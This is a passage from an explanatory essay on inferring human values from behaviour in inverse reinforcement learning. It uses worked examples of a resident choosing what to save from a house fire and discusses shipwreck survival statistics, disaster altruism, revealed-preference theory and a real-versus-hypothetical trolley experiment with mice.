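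The rescuer's account is useful evidence, but it comes after the event, when memory, modesty and the public's expectations may have shaped it. Only survivors can give one, and people who thought carefully about the danger and stayed outside are unlikely to appear in any collection of rescuers' stories. An observer who read only these stories might therefore overestimate how often people in danger act without thinking.

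### A weaker preference or noisier choices

When behaviour changes under stress, the observer has to decide whether the reward function or the planner has changed. Suppose the resident chooses the album over the laptop 95 per cent of the time when calm, but only 75 per cent of the time under alarm, with the same odds of success.

For a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two options, the logarithm of the odds equals the inverse temperature times the difference in value:

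$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(v_{\text{album}} - v_{\text{laptop}}).$$

The left-hand side is 2.94 in calm conditions and 1.10 under alarm. If $\beta$ is 1 in both conditions, the album's advantage has shrunk to 1.10. If the resident's values have stayed the same, $\beta$ has fallen from 1 to $1.10/2.94 \approx 0.37$ and the choices have become noisier. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so watching the resident choose between the same two objects many more times would not distinguish them.

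A second pair of objects can distinguish these two explanations. Suppose the resident, when calm, also chooses a box of letters over a camera 88 per cent of the time. If alarm multiplies all log-odds by 0.37, the log-odds of choosing the letters fall from 1.99 to 0.74, and the resident should choose them 68 per cent of the time. If alarm has only made the album less attractive, the resident should still choose the letters 88 per cent of the time.

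The observer should consider several other explanations. Alarm may make the resident grab the laptop out of habit, without choosing, on 21 per cent of occasions, which would give $0.95 \times 0.79 = 0.75$. Or the resident may panic on 44 per cent of occasions and pick an object at random. Each explanation in the following table reproduces the fall from 95 to 75 per cent.

| What alarm does | Letters chosen over the camera under alarm |
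|---|---|
| Makes all choices noisier | 68% |
| Makes the resident pick at random on 44% of occasions | 71% |
| Makes the album less valuable | 88% |
| Triggers a habit of grabbing the laptop on 21% of occasions | 88% |
| Triggers a habit of grabbing whichever object is electronic on 21% of occasions | 69% |

Noise would therefore explain a figure of 68 per cent well, but so would a habit of grabbing electronic devices. A third pair of objects would distinguish the two explanations if the habit favoured the object the resident prefers when calm. Suppose the resident, when calm, chooses a phone over a vase 88 per cent of the time. Noise would again reduce this to 68 per cent, while the habit would raise it to 91 per cent.

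The observer cannot distinguish noise from a uniform loss of interest, however many pairs the resident chooses between. If alarm made the resident care only 37 per cent as much about every object, all the log-odds would fall in the same proportion. The observer would have to decide on other grounds whether a person in a fire wants everything less or just chooses less carefully.

The test also needs many more choices than any real resident will make. With 50 choices under alarm, a true rate of 68 per cent would usually give an observed rate between 55 and 81 per cent, and a true rate of 88 per cent would give one between 79 and 97. These ranges barely overlap, so 50 choices might be just enough to tell noise from a change in the album's value, but they could not distinguish 68 per cent from 71 or 69. The observer would also have to estimate the calm rates and the effect on the first pair,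 which adds uncertainty.

### Why habit does more damage than noise

If the observer doesn't know that alarm has made the resident's choices noisier, the mistake may do surprisingly little harm. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every value by the same number. An observer who assumes an inverse temperature of $\beta'$ when the true one is $\beta$ can therefore reproduce the resident's behaviour exactly with the reward function

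$$R' = \frac{\beta}{\beta'} R.$$

This is the true reward function in different units. With a true $\beta$ of 0.37 and an assumed value of 1, the observer infers an advantage of 1.10 for the album over the laptop, when the true figure is 2.94, and 0.74 for the letters over the camera, when the true figure is 1.99. Both inferred advantages are too small by the same factor, so the objects keep their order and the best plans stay the same. The wrong temperature therefore adds no new ambiguity to IRL, though the others remain.

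The units matter when the observer combines evidence from different situations. Suppose the observer learns about the album and the laptop from a fire, but about the letters and the camera from calm choices. If the observer assumes a $\beta$ of 1 in both situations, the estimated advantage of the album over the laptop is 1.10, and that of the letters over the camera is 1.99. The observer would conclude that the resident's preference for the letters over the camera is stronger than the preference for the album over the laptop, when the opposite is true.

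A wrong temperature can also affect a system that uses the inferred reward to act. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees about new environments to this case, adding an error term proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour. Their learner acts with the same amount of randomness that it assumes for the expert. If the inferred rewards are too small, the learner will choose more randomly than it should, even though it ranks the outcomes correctly.

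Noise in the resident's choices is harmless in this sense only if it is uniform. If the resident chose calmly in the hall but almost at random in the smoke upstairs, an observer who assumed the choices were equally random throughout the house would underestimate how differently the resident valued the objects upstairs.

Habit can do much more damage because it favours particular actions. Suppose again that the resident prefers the album and chooses it 95 per cent of the time when calm. If alarm triggers a habit of taking the laptop on a fraction $h$ of occasions, the resident saves the album at a rate of

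$$p = 0.95\,(1-h).$$

When $h$ is above 47 per cent, the resident saves the laptop more often than the album. An observer who allows only for noise will infer that the resident prefers the laptop, because ordinary noise can lower the album's rate to 50 per cent but not below it. At $h = 60$ per cent, the resident saves the album 38 per cent of the time, and the observer would rate the laptop 0.49 higher than the album. Recording more fires would only make the observer more confident in this wrong inference.

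An observer could allow for habits by giving each routine action a bonus in the model. But in the choice between the laptop and the album, a bonus for grabbing the laptop has the same effect as a higher reward for having it. To separate the two, the observer needs a case of outcome devaluation, in which the habit remains but the reward is gone. For instance, the resident might pick up a laptop that stopped working the day before, or one whose replacement is already in the car.

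### Wrong assumptions about patience and danger

Smeets and colleagues suggest instead that stress in the habit experiments may lead people to prioritise short-term goals over long-term ones, rather than make them act out of habit. The simplest way to represent this in a Markov decision process is to lower the discount factor.

The earlier laptop example shows what happens if the observer overlooks such a change. When the resident's discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the route through the study was worth 4 and going straight outside was worth 5. If alarm makes a resident with $\beta = 1$ this impatient, they take the route through the study 27 per cent of the time.

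If the observer still assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and knows the other rewards, the reward $x$ for coming out with the laptop must satisfy $0.9x = 4$, so $x \approx 4.4$. This estimate implies that the resident would rather get out with nothing than with the laptop, but the resident actually values getting out with the laptop twice as highly. Changing the units cannot correct the estimate, because it reverses the order of the two outcomes.

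A mistaken transition model can distort the inferred reward in a similar way. Suppose that leaving at once is worth 1, being trapped is worth −5, and the resident goes upstairs for the album half the time. If the resident is Boltzmann-rational, the two options must have the same expected value. If the true chance of success is 0.6, the album is worth 5, because $0.6 \times 5 - 0.4 \times 5 = 1$. An observer who thinks the chance is 0.8 will infer that the album is worth only 2.5, because $0.8 \times 2.5 - 0.2 \times 5 = 1$. The observer undervalues the album because the resident accepted a greater danger for it than the observer realises. Skalse and Abate note that Viano and colleagues have proposed an algorithm designed to handle such mistakes better.

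### When a nearly correct model is not good enough

Real behaviour is bound to differ somewhat from any simple model of it. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers can already see differences between data from people and data generated from the standard assumptions. More psychology would improve the models but never perfect them, so it matters whether a nearly correct behavioural model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's policy can depart from each standard model before the inference goes wrong.

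The answer depends partly on which choice the observer is learning from. If a slight habit meant that the resident chose the album over the laptop 68 per cent of the time instead of 73, the inferred difference in value would fall from about 1 to 0.75, a change most observers could tolerate.

The same small habit can be disastrous when the observer is trying to learn how bad a rare outcome is. Imagine two exits that are equally convenient, except that the front door carries an extra risk of one in 1,000 that the resident will be trapped. Let $D$ be how much worse being trapped is than getting out. With $\beta = 1$, the resident chooses the safer back door with probability

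$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.001D}}.$$

If $D$ is 100, this is 52.5 per cent. Suppose a slight habit of using the front door reduces it to 47.5 per cent. The observer estimates $D$ by dividing the log-odds of the resident's choices by 0.001, which multiplies any error by 1,000. The result is −100. The observer would conclude that the resident wants to be trapped as much as they in fact dread it, and a robot that relied on this estimate would lead them into the fire.

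Nobody would accept that estimate, because we already assume that people do not want to be trapped in burning houses. A smaller error might be more dangerous because it would be easier to believe. If habit reduced the rate only slightly, from 52.5 to 51 per cent, the observer would infer a $D$ of about 40. That number looks plausible, but a robot using it would expose the resident to two and a half times as much risk for the sake of the album as the resident would want. This problem is likely to be common in emergencies because they often involve small chances of terrible outcomes.

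Before Skalse and Abate's analysis, Chan and colleagues studied the problem empirically in *Human irrationality*, the source of the earlier example of an optimist near a dangerous hole. They simulated people with many biases from the psychological literature. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

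This gives observers a reason to improve their models even if they can never perfect them. In the example of the two exits, an observer who discovered the habit and corrected for four of its five percentage points would estimate $D$ at about 60 instead of −100. That estimate is still well below 100, but the robot would head for the door.

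## Hidden beliefs, options and abilities, tested on shipwrecks

A resident who stays calm, has no habit of grabbing the laptop and plans perfectly can still mislead an observer. What people do in a fire also depends on what they believe about it, which options they notice and what they are able to do. An observer outside usually can't see any of this, and can easily mistake the effect of a false belief or a bad knee for a sign of what the resident values.

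### What the resident believed

Suppose the resident has escaped and then goes back in for the album, a trip of five minutes. The resident believes that the fire will kill anyone inside with probability $r$ in each minute, so their estimated chance of surviving the trip is $s = (1-r)^5$. The earlier condition for fetching a single object still applies, except that every failed attempt is now fatal. The trip therefore makes sense only if the resident values the album at more than $(1-s)/s$ times their own life.

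| Believed risk of death per minute | Believed chance of coming out | Going back shows the album is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.05 of the resident's life |
| 2% | 90% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 59% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 33% | 2.05 |

An observer who correctly measures the risk at 10 per cent a minute will conclude that the album is worth at least 0.69 of the resident's life. If the resident thought the risk was 2 per cent a minute, the trip shows only that the album is worth more than 0.11. The observer's minimum is then more than six times too high, even though the resident planned well.

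Different beliefs can also make people with the same values act differently. A resident who values the album at a fifth of their life will go back for it if they believe the risk is below about 3.6 per cent a minute. A neighbour who values their own album just as much may stay outside because they have just seen flames on the stairs and believe the risk is higher.

In a 2017 essay on the effects of wrong models in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work might believe it works, might have picked up the wrong pill, or might want the side effects. Only the last explanation involves an unusual preference.

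Inferring beliefs and rewards together is much harder than inferring rewards alone. In the earlier example of a house with 100 states and four actions, the resident's behaviour already gave too little information to determine the 400 rewards. Describing the resident's beliefs as well adds 40,000 numbers, because the observer needs a probability for each of 100 next states after each of the 400 combinations of state and action.

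Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true odds. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that methods which learn directly from recorded transitions, without a written transition model, make it implicitly. The assumption suits a commuter who drives the same road every day much better than a resident facing their first fire.

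An observer who already knows the reward can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions on the beliefs, they could infer how each server thought serve direction affected the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues argue that the servers played less than perfectly because their beliefs were distorted.

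The same reasoning can help with some choices in a fire. A resident who goes back for a wallet containing \$100 almost certainly values their life at far more than that. If they value it at \$1 million or more, they must have believed that the risk of dying on the trip was below about one in 10,000. This inference works only because the value of the money is fairly clear. It doesn't work for the album, because nobody knows the album's value, which is what the observer wanted to find out.

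Other researchers try to infer beliefs and rewards together. According to Rawat and Rust, Baker and colleagues model people as planners who may act on false beliefs, and Hoiles and colleagues studied YouTube comments with a model in which attention takes effort. These methods still need a model of how people take in information, and an observer of a fire would have to guess what the resident could see and hear.

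In some comparisons, the resident's beliefs about the risk don't matter. Suppose the album and a box of letters are on the same shelf, and the resident can carry only one. The danger is the same for both, so it cancels out, as the resident's own life did in the order-of-rescue rule. Once the resident is at the shelf, their choice shows which one they value more, but not how much they value either compared with their own safety.

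### Beliefs about conditions the observer has never watched

An observer might try to learn a person's beliefs from how they act on ordinary days, then use those beliefs to predict what the person would do in an emergency. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far this can succeed. The paper focuses on AI systems, but its results cover anything that chooses the best action according to some causal model of the world.

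They give the observer very good information, including the agent's decisions and the result and reward of each. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the result of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it. Even so, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do when something changes.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In the original population, treatment A works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment B for 60 per cent. They construct two causal models that agree on everything the observer can record in that population. Then patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. In the first model, A then works for 20 per cent of patients and B for 80 per cent, while in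 the second, A works for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. The observer does not know which model the system has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues also give the exact condition under which the observer can rule out a decision. In the simplest case, where the agent receives no other information and results are either good or bad, the observer can be sure that the agent will not choose A under a new condition $z$ only if

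$$P_B(z \text{ and good}) + P_A(z \text{ and bad}) > 1.$$

Here $P_B(z \text{ and good})$ is how often, in the original environment, $z$ held and treatment B gave a good result. In the example the sum is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$, which is too small for the observer to rule anything out. Each term is at most the frequency with which $z$ held under that treatment, so the observer can rule something out only if the "new" condition was already present more than half the time, averaged over the two treatments.

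The resident's hall almost never fills with smoke, so without further assumptions, even years of ordinary behaviour cannot rule out any belief about what smoke does, or any action based on that belief. In practice, an observer would assume that the resident knows smoke is dangerous. This is very likely true, but the observer knows it from experience of people in general, not from the resident's behaviour.

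### What the resident was choosing between

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. They miss a cheaper packet nearby that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

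Suppose the resident values the album at 2, the laptop at 1 and leaving with nothing at 0. Smoke hides the shelf with the album, so the resident sees a choice between the laptop and nothing, and takes the laptop. An observer thinks the resident could also have taken the album, and weighs these values against the same values with the album and laptop swapped, as in the earlier Bayesian example. The observer will be 73 per cent sure that the resident prefers the laptop after one such fire, and 95 per cent sure after three.

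An observer who knows about the hidden shelf would arrive at 0.55 after one fire and 0.64 after three. These figures are slightly above one half because someone who values the laptop at 2 is a little more likely to take it than someone who values it at 1. The choice reveals very little about the album, and more fires of the same kind add hardly anything.

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in simulations. Their simulated people crossed grids of 400 squares, some of which contained lava, and picked the best route from a random list. A robot then inferred what they wanted, using an incorrect list of the routes they could have taken. In most runs, the error did not change how well the robot then acted.

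The robot made its serious errors when its list included the best route, which was closed to the person, but lacked some routes the person could take. It then lost an average of 2.06 compared with a robot that had the correct list, and almost 25 in the worst run. Reaching the goal was worth 2. When the robot's list contained all the person's routes plus some better ones, the average loss was only 0.23.

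For example, a person may have two terrible routes and pick the slightly less terrible one. If the other route is missing from the robot's list, the chosen route can be the worst one on it. The robot will then infer that the person likes lava and long walks, when the opposite is true. This cannot happen if the list includes everything the person could have done, because it will then include something worse than what they chose.

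For this reason Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards a longer list of options. Someone observing a fire could include desperate options, such as jumping from an upper window. Suppose a resident crawls out through a burning kitchen because the only alternative was to jump. An observer who does not think of the window, and believes the front door was clear, may wonder what the resident wanted from the kitchen. But a longer list would not have helped with the hidden shelf, where the observer mistakenly included an option the resident did not have.

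### What the resident was able to do

Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who wrongly believes someone can take an action may infer that the person strongly prefers not to take it. A resident with an injured knee who leaves the album upstairs may seem not to care about it.

Lower ability can have a large effect even when the trip is possible. Suppose the observer thinks that fetching the album takes five minutes, but the resident would need ten. If the risk of dying is 10 per cent a minute, the resident's chance of coming out is 35 per cent instead of 59, so the trip makes sense only if the album is worth more than 1.87 times the resident's own life. The observer sees the resident stay outside and concludes that the album is worth less than 0.69 times the resident's life. The correct upper limit of 1.87 is so high that the decision is almost no evidence of how much the resident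 values the album.

People can also be wrong about their own abilities. The resident decides whether to go in based on how fast they expect to be, but their actual speed affects their chance of coming out. An observer who learns only that the resident died cannot tell whether they knowingly accepted a high risk or expected to be quicker.

### Estimating how much a record leaves out

Hospital records contain far more decisions than records of fires, but they have similar gaps. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for estimating how much relevant information is missing from such records. One of its tests used the records of real intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. For each hour, they give the time, 14 clinical variables, and whether the patient received a drug to raise blood pressure, a dose of intravenous fluid,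 both or neither. They may leave out what clinicians learned from examining the patient.

If clinicians treat two patients with identical recorded data differently, no rule based on those data can match both decisions. The method first fits a single reward function to all the patients, using a form of maximum entropy IRL. It then keeps that function fixed and adds a separate adjustment to the reward for each patient's stay, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small. The size of the adjustments needed to explain the decisions is the estimate of how much information is missing.

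The researchers first checked this on simulated walkers whose hidden instructions they knew. When one hidden instruction determined whether each walker turned left or right at a junction, the average adjustment was 1.2. When the same instruction determined two turns, it was 1.1. With a separate instruction for each turn, it rose to 2.7, so the measure tracked the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions.

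The results for intensive care were as follows.

| Information given to the method | Decisions matched by one reward function | Decisions matched after adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and variables that predict little | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Everything recorded | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

The rise from 63 to 89 per cent is unsurprising, because the method can fit up to 120 separate numbers for each stay to the same decisions it has to match. The size of the adjustments is better evidence, because it hardly changed when the researchers added uninformative variables but fell by more than half when they added everything in the record.

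But an observer cannot tell from a large adjustment what is missing, or even whether the missing thing is information. Mathematically, each adjustment is an extra reward for some actions, so the same adjustment could come from a clinician who noticed that a patient looked worse than expected from the numbers, one who dislikes giving fluids, or one who made a mistake. Similarly, an observer could explain a resident's return to the fire by adding a large reward for the album, when the resident had actually heard a firefighter say that the stairs were safe.

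### From the Titanic to eighteen ships

Shipwrecks should be useful for studying what people protect first, because they put many people in the same danger at once and passenger lists often record who survived. The best-known case is the Titanic, which took 160 minutes to sink in 1912. About 70 per cent of the women and children survived, compared with 20 per cent of the men. The Lusitania sank in less than 20 minutes after a torpedo hit it in 1915, and women and men survived at similar rates.

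Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared the two wrecks in 2010 and concluded that people fleeing a fast-sinking ship act on an urge to save themselves, and that social norms such as "women and children first" need time to override it. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) tested this idea and several others on 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011, with more than 15,000 people on board in total.

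Even for the Titanic and the Lusitania alone, passengers' beliefs offer another explanation. People on a slowly sinking ship may not realise at first that it is sinking. Suppose a man gives his seat in a lifeboat to a woman who would otherwise certainly die. If he is 90 per cent sure of getting a later boat, his choice shows only that he values her life at more than a tenth of his own. If he is only 10 per cent sure, it shows that he values her life at more than nine tenths of his own. The records give how long a ship took to sink, but not how long the people on board thought they had.

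The Titanic was unusual among the 18 disasters. Women were clearly more likely to survive than men only on the Titanic and HMS Birkenhead, and clearly less likely in 11 disasters. There was no clear difference in the other five. The Birkenhead is weak evidence about how often men follow the norm. It carried fewer than ten women, and Elinder and Erixson added it to their list because people often credit it with giving rise to the phrase "women and children first".

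In the 16 wrecks that nobody had analysed in this way before, 17.9 per cent of women and 34.6 per cent of men survived. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, although their duty was to evacuate the passengers safely. Nine of the 16 captains went down with their ships. Children seem to have fared worst, but their survival rates are available for only nine of these ships.

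The speed of sinking made no clear difference to women's survival relative to men's. It was 0.5 percentage points better on ships that sank quickly when Elinder and Erixson tested speed alone, and 3.2 points better when they tested all their hypotheses together. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. This counts against the conclusion drawn from the Titanic and the Lusitania, but only six of the 16 ships sank quickly, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

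The captain's orders may have mattered more. In the joint test, an order to save women and children first was associated with a rise of 9.6 percentage points in women's survival relative to men's ($p = 0.019$). When Elinder and Erixson tested the order by itself, the figure was 1.9 points and not significant ($p = 0.477$). All three ships with the order sank before the First World War, and two of them were British. Women did worse before the war and on British ships, so testing the order by itself could hide a benefit from it.

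But three ships are very few. Although the joint test covers 10,976 people, its result is less precise than that sample size implies, because each captain gave or withheld the order for everyone on board at once. Captains also gave the order on the Titanic and the Lusitania, and including those two ships strengthens the result. But women had a clear advantage on only two of the five ships with the order, the Titanic and the Birkenhead.

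### Survival is an outcome, not a choice

Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes behaviour in these disasters. What this shows about human values depends on what would have happened if nobody had helped. They recognise that a small disadvantage for women would be hard to interpret, because help might have prevented a larger one, but they treat a large disadvantage as evidence that men rarely followed the norm.

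But the same objection applies to a large disadvantage. Suppose a ship carries 500 men and 500 women, and 173 men and 90 women survive, close to the average rates in the 16 wrecks. Two different explanations would fit identical lists of survivors. Perhaps everyone tried to save only themselves and the men were better at it. Or perhaps 223 men and 40 women would have survived without help, but 50 of the men gave up their places to 50 other women. In the second case, one man in ten sacrificed his life for a woman, and more than half of the surviving women owed their lives to such a man.

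There are some reasons to doubt that the natural gap was that large, but the lists are not enough to settle the question. Steinhardt and Evans note a related problem with learning values from history books and videos, which do not separate people's actions from the situations they were in. A survivor in a lifeboat may have pushed their way in, obeyed an officer or fallen in from the deck.

Several explanations fit the main results, and most of them could be true together.

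| Explanation | What it could account for | What would help to separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Values: most people put their own lives first | Women survived at half the rate of men, and crews outlived passengers | Accounts of who took or gave up a seat when nobody was giving orders |
| Strength: men could climb sloping stairs, push through debris or swim better | Women, children and older people fared worse | Comparisons of men and women with similar strength and swimming ability |
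| Orders backed by force | Women did well on the Titanic, and possibly better wherever captains gave the order | Comparisons of boats on the same ship, loaded with and without armed officers |
| Knowledge of the ship | Crews fared better than passengers | Survival of passengers who had sailed on the ship before |
| Access to boats | First-class passengers and crew fared better | Survival of men and women who started equally close to a boat |

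Force is especially important for interpreting the Titanic. Elinder and Erixson cite reports that officers shot at men who disobeyed the order, and compare this with laboratory games in which selfish players share money because someone else can punish them if they don't. A man who steps back from a lifeboat because an officer has a gun may care nothing for the women who take his place. The gun changes what will happen if he climbs in, which can explain his choice without any change in his reward function.

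Elinder and Erixson also found that the gap between women's and men's survival rates shrank after the First World War, by 8.5 percentage points in the separate test and 7.3 in the joint one, where the evidence was weaker ($p = 0.074$). They suggest that women had learned to swim better and wore less restrictive clothing. If so, women's survival improved because they were better able to save themselves. An observer who treated survival rates as a measure of chivalry would conclude that men had become kinder, even if men's willingness to help had not changed.

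Passengers travelling in groups were less likely to survive than those travelling alone. They may have waited for relatives or gone back for them, which would suggest that they cared about something besides their own survival. But a group also moves more slowly through a crowded corridor, whatever its members value. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know whether people in groups passed up chances to leave.

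### Helping after a disaster

Research on other disasters portrays human behaviour much more favourably. According to *Altruism and its relationship to resilience during disaster*, the American military began funding teams of university researchers around 1950 to study how civilians respond to stressful conditions. Military officials assumed that people would panic and become aggressive. *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, a study of an evacuation drill, calls the belief in widespread panic and selfishness a misconception that the media often reinforce.

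*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* summarises research on how people behaved after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Interviews, observation and documents showed that helping was by far the main response, although the media reported massive antisocial behaviour. In another study, recent evacuees played two cooperation games and still cooperated substantially despite their circumstances.

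*Theorizing disaster communitas* describes the work of the writer Rebecca Solnit, who examined events including the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and Hurricane Katrina. She argues that disasters reveal who we are, and that people's responses show they are generous and want connection and purpose. If she is right, emergencies may be very good places to learn human values, but the shipwrecks are hard to understand.

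One way to reconcile the two is to compare how much risk the helper takes. Suppose someone values a stranger's life a tenth as much as their own. They would not give up a guaranteed place in a lifeboat to save the stranger. But they would search a damaged building if doing so gave them a 1 per cent risk of death and raised the stranger's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, because $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ is greater than 0.01. The same values could therefore make someone seem selfish on a ship and generous after an earthquake.

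People may also help because others expect it and would think badly of them if they refused. This could matter more among neighbours who will meet again than among passengers on a sinking ship. An observer could test this by comparing help that others would notice with help that nobody would know about. People whom nobody helped are less likely to survive to be interviewed, so survivors' accounts probably overstate how common help was.

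Disasters may also change people's values instead of revealing them. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* cites a study in which a tsunami increased trust five years later, and a review of 16 papers in which Bauer and colleagues found that people affected by war violence behaved more generously or cooperatively in experimental games than people less affected. If disasters only revealed what people were already like, we would not expect such differences years afterwards, unless more trusting people were more likely to survive or to stay. Measuring the same people before and after a disaster would help to separate these possibilities, but researchers rarely know in advance whom a disaster will strike.

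## Stated values, reflection and acting under doubt

Suppose an observer has overcome all these difficulties and knows exactly which reward function led to the resident's choice. The stairs were as dangerous as they looked, the resident wasn't acting out of habit, and at that moment the resident wanted the laptop more than the album. A week later, the resident says that leaving the album was the worst mistake of their life. The observer still has to decide whether that reward function describes the resident's values.

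### Choice as the measure of preference

Economists and philosophers have argued over a similar problem since 1938, when Paul Samuelson published *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Samuelson wanted a theory of what people buy that made no claims about their satisfaction, which nobody could measure. He relied instead on the rule that a shopper's choices should be consistent. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another should not buy the second when they could afford the first. An economist can check this from receipts, without asking the shopper anything.

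If people's choices show what they prefer, a resident who takes the laptop when the album is just as easy to save prefers the laptop, whatever they say later. This view relies on acts that require people to give something up. It also stops observers from overruling people about their own lives, since anyone who dislikes a choice can usually find a reason to say the person was not thinking clearly.

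Amartya Sen criticised the approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing an option they expect to leave them worse off because they think they ought to choose it. In later work he described a guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing when only one is left. The guest breaks Samuelson's rule, but anyone who knows that taking the last apple is impolite will understand why. A passenger who accepts a lifeboat seat when two are left but refuses the last one would look inconsistent in the same way.

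The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so a choice alone cannot reveal a preference. For example, a person may walk to a closed café because they want coffee and wrongly believe it is open. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman treats a preference as a judgement in which a person compares two options based on everything they consider relevant.

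*In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (Johanna Thoma, 2021) argues that this objection is weaker than it seems. Thoma accepts that economists have to describe the options as the chooser saw them, which requires some knowledge of the chooser's beliefs. But she argues that they can then still treat preferences as patterns in choices, without making any claim about the judgement behind them.

Thoma's reply seems right for an observer who wants to predict what people will do. It is less helpful for a robot meant to help the resident, because a pattern in someone's choices may include tendencies they would gladly lose. Sotala gives another reason for caution, which is that psychologists have found that wanting something and liking it depend on different brain processes, and that some interventions suppress one without the other. A resident could feel a strong pull towards the laptop in the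 smoke and get no pleasure from having saved it. Sotala suspects that liking matters more for human values, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

However, fear does not always distort people's judgement. Sotala also describes someone out alone at night who begins to see the streets as dangerous or safe, and finds a familiar route unpleasant. This change is useful to the person walking home. Similarly, someone in a fire might die if they valued their photographs as much as they usually do.

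### Testing both views on the resident's regret

The two views agree if the resident regrets the choice because of something they learned later. Suppose the resident thought the stairs were about to collapse, then learned that they were sound. Thoma would describe the choice as one between saving the laptop safely and probably dying while fetching the album. The resident can prefer the album to the laptop, regret the decision, and still have chosen well on the information available.

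The views differ when the resident has learned nothing new and simply says, "I wasn't thinking." Someone who goes only by choices can say that the resident preferred the laptop on the night and prefers the album now, while someone who goes by reflection will say that the resident valued the album all along and failed to act on it. Both accounts fit the facts, but they lead to different plans. A fire engineer predicting where the resident will go in the next fire should expect the laptop again, whereas a robot fetching something for the resident should probably choose the album.

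A third possibility, which is harder for the reflective view, is that the resident regrets losing the album because people miss what they have lost. The resident still has the laptop and can see that it is only a laptop, while the album is gone for good. A resident who had saved the album and lost ten years of work might have been just as sorry. If so, the regret depends on which object burned and isn't evidence that the album mattered more.

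A calculation with invented figures shows how much weight regret deserves. One rescue of the laptop leaves an observer with a probability of 0.27 that the album is worth more, under the assumptions of the earlier Bayesian example. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who value the album more would regret leaving it, and so would 40 per cent of those who value the laptop more. After hearing of the regret, the observer's probability becomes

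$$\frac{0.27 \times 0.8}{0.27 \times 0.8 + 0.73 \times 0.4} \approx 0.43.$$

The regret is useful evidence, but the laptop is still slightly more likely to be the favourite. The album would be the likelier favourite only if regret were more than 2.7 times as common among people who value the album more as among people who value the laptop more. An observer could estimate that ratio by asking people who saved their albums how they feel about their laptops.

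We therefore have to specify the conditions under which the person reflects, such as a few months later, with a clear idea of what each object would have meant. Choosing those conditions is a normative assumption. Considering only the choice made in the smoke is also one, and it seems the less reasonable of the two for a robot that is supposed to help.

### What people say and what they do

If calm judgement matters, an observer might ask the resident in advance which object they would save. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested how closely answers to hypothetical questions match what people do when the choice is real. They used a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person.

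They used mice in place of people. One at a time, 192 students entered a room with two cages connected to an electric shock machine. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give a very painful but non-lethal shock to the cage with five mice, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the cage with one. The timer then started. No mouse received a shock, but the students did not know that. Another 83 students only read a description of this situation and said whether they would press the button.

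In the imagined version, 34 per cent left the five mice to be shocked, compared with 16 per cent in the real one ($p = 0.017$). People were therefore more willing to hurt one mouse to spare five when the choice was real than when they imagined it. Bostyn and colleagues note that this conflicts with a leading theory of moral thinking, which would predict that the stronger emotions of a real dilemma make people less willing to harm the one.

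All the students had also judged ten imaginary dilemmas, mostly about people. Those more inclined to sacrifice one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button. For each extra point on a five-point scale, the odds roughly doubled ($p = 0.030$). Among students facing real cages, the odds of pressing it rose by only about a third, which could easily have been chance ($p = 0.406$). Measures of empathy and antisocial tendencies did not predict what students did in the real situation either.

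The students' answers to the imaginary dilemmas did little to predict who would press the button, but they did predict how the students felt about the decision. Those who favoured saving the greater number reported less doubt and discomfort, and those of them who pressed the button did so sooner.

Several features of the experiment make its results less certain. On average, the students said afterwards that they had been 55 per cent sure that no shock would come. Only 12 were completely sure, and leaving them out did not change the results, but it is hard to claim that everyone thought the danger was real. The students in the real version had judged the imaginary dilemmas one or two weeks earlier, while the others judged them immediately before answering about the mice. This second group may have remembered their answers and tried to be consistent. Only one group had to decide within 20 seconds,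 so we cannot tell whether the difference came from the mice being real or from the hurry.

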